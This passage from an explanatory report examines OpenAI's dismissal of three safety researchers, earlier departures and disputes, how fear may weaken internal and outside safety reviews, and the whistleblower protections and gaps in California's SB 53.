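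The explanation for Wang's dismissal is the weakest part of OpenAI's account. If the company did not object to her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something else, such as what she did with the email. Wang says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents with anyone. OpenAI also invited suspicion by dismissing three prominent critics on the same day, reportedly for different offences. But an investigation into one leak can uncover unrelated misconduct, and OpenAI says it found more than it has disclosed.

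OpenAI has been in similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed adult mode, for what it said was an unrelated reason. These cases make retaliation easier to believe, but each is disputed, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem.

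The dismissals may also have been an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped they resulted from a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI probably holds records that would settle some of this. Wang's requests to the IT department and Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt should both be dated. A copy of the rules in force in August would show whether they prohibited Signal. The disappearing messages may be gone for good, in which case neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. Korbak calls such messages "basic security best practice", but deleting them also destroyed evidence that might have cleared his name.

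Since the letter, Greenblatt has denied giving confidential information to The Information. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although the researchers' defence is that they revealed nothing confidential.

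The researchers' main fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of the outside organisations to examine its models. It is less clear how much METR will be able to see and publish, since METR said in October that OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier trial of the arrangement.

### Failed routes or lost arguments

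People who resign over safety often blame the company for ignoring its own experts, and there is some support for this. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time, and his team still didn't get the computing power the company had promised. Robinson was in one of the best positions at the company to improve its launches, but concluded that he could do more outside it.

The executives may instead have listened and disagreed. A company with thousands of employees can't follow every researcher's advice, and the researchers it overrules are sometimes wrong.

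Many employees who shared the concerns of those who left evidently stayed. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues.

A resignation alone can't show whether the company ignored an objection or considered and rejected it. The emails in which two employees warned OpenAI about poor monitoring are better evidence of failure than any of these resignations, because they were sent before the Hugging Face attack and described a weakness that OpenAI later confirmed.

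People also leave for ordinary reasons. Mint's list of prominent departures from OpenAI in 2026 includes the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers. Of the ten people on it besides Robinson, only two had safety or ethics in their job titles. These departures show high turnover, but not that either of those two had lost an argument about a launch.

### What leaving does to the next objection

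An employee who resigns can put pressure on a company that they could not exert from inside. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Three days later, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, but not Amodei's change of mind, which Amodei dated to the previous few months. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon called a "holy s—" moment, had also appeared two weeks before he resigned.

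Pressure from researchers who have left works slowly and affects the whole industry. It is less useful for stopping a particular launch, because they no longer see the test results or attend meetings about it. Robinson can criticise OpenAI's thirteenth launch in a newspaper but can't ask for a change to its safety report. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so his expertise stayed in the field, though OpenAI lost it.

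The effect on those who stay can matter even more. As an invented example, suppose five people review a model with a serious fault, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it and speaking up. If they act independently:

chance that at least one speaks up = 1 − (1 − chance for each)^(number of reviewers)

| Situation | Reviewers | Chance for each | Chance that at least one speaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
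| Nobody has left | 5 | 30% | 83% |
| Two resign | 3 | 30% | 66% |
| Nobody leaves, but all are afraid | 5 | 15% | 56% |
| Two are dismissed, and the rest are afraid | 3 | 15% | 39% |

In this example, fear does more damage than the loss of two of the five reviewers. A dismissal can frighten colleagues even if the company had a good reason for it, because those who don't know the reason can't tell what would get them dismissed too. A resignation need not have this effect. The real sizes of these effects are unknown.

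Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is secondhand and he has a grievance, but it would be surprising if nobody had become more careful. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look, so fear could weaken the outside checks that OpenAI has promised.

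OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and that its staff debate safety every day. thezvi pointed out that the company would say this whether or not it meant it, and thought an early test would be whether it gave employees clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Such rules would help even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three researchers, because the next tester would know what was allowed.

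### What the law in California protects

Researchers in California have had some legal protection since 1 January 2026, when the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employers must tell staff about these rights and provide an anonymous way to report dangers.

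Part of the burden of proof falls on the company, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. A lawsuit over a dismissal would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher shows that the Act covers both the job and the warning.
2. The researcher shows that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal.
3. The company must then prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for the dismissal.

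If Korbak sued and got past the second step, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of the breach of trust it has so far declined to describe. Mishandling confidential information could well count as an independent reason, so he might still lose. But a court would have examined evidence that nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check.

The Act has large gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify. It protects warnings to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate or act on them. It does not protect warnings to reporters or groups such as METR. The Act could therefore protect the warnings Korbak gave inside OpenAI, but probably not what he told METR.

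The danger must also meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who warned about a bioweapon would have a good claim to protection, but one who objected to a flattering chatbot or a sexual companion for teenagers would usually have to rely on other California laws, such as those that protect workers who report illegal conduct.

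Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reported that some advocates think the law no longer protects whistleblowers effectively. That may be too harsh, since the law gives safety staff a right to sue and requires the company to justify its actions. But a company can comply fully, keep the employee who objected, and still launch on schedule.
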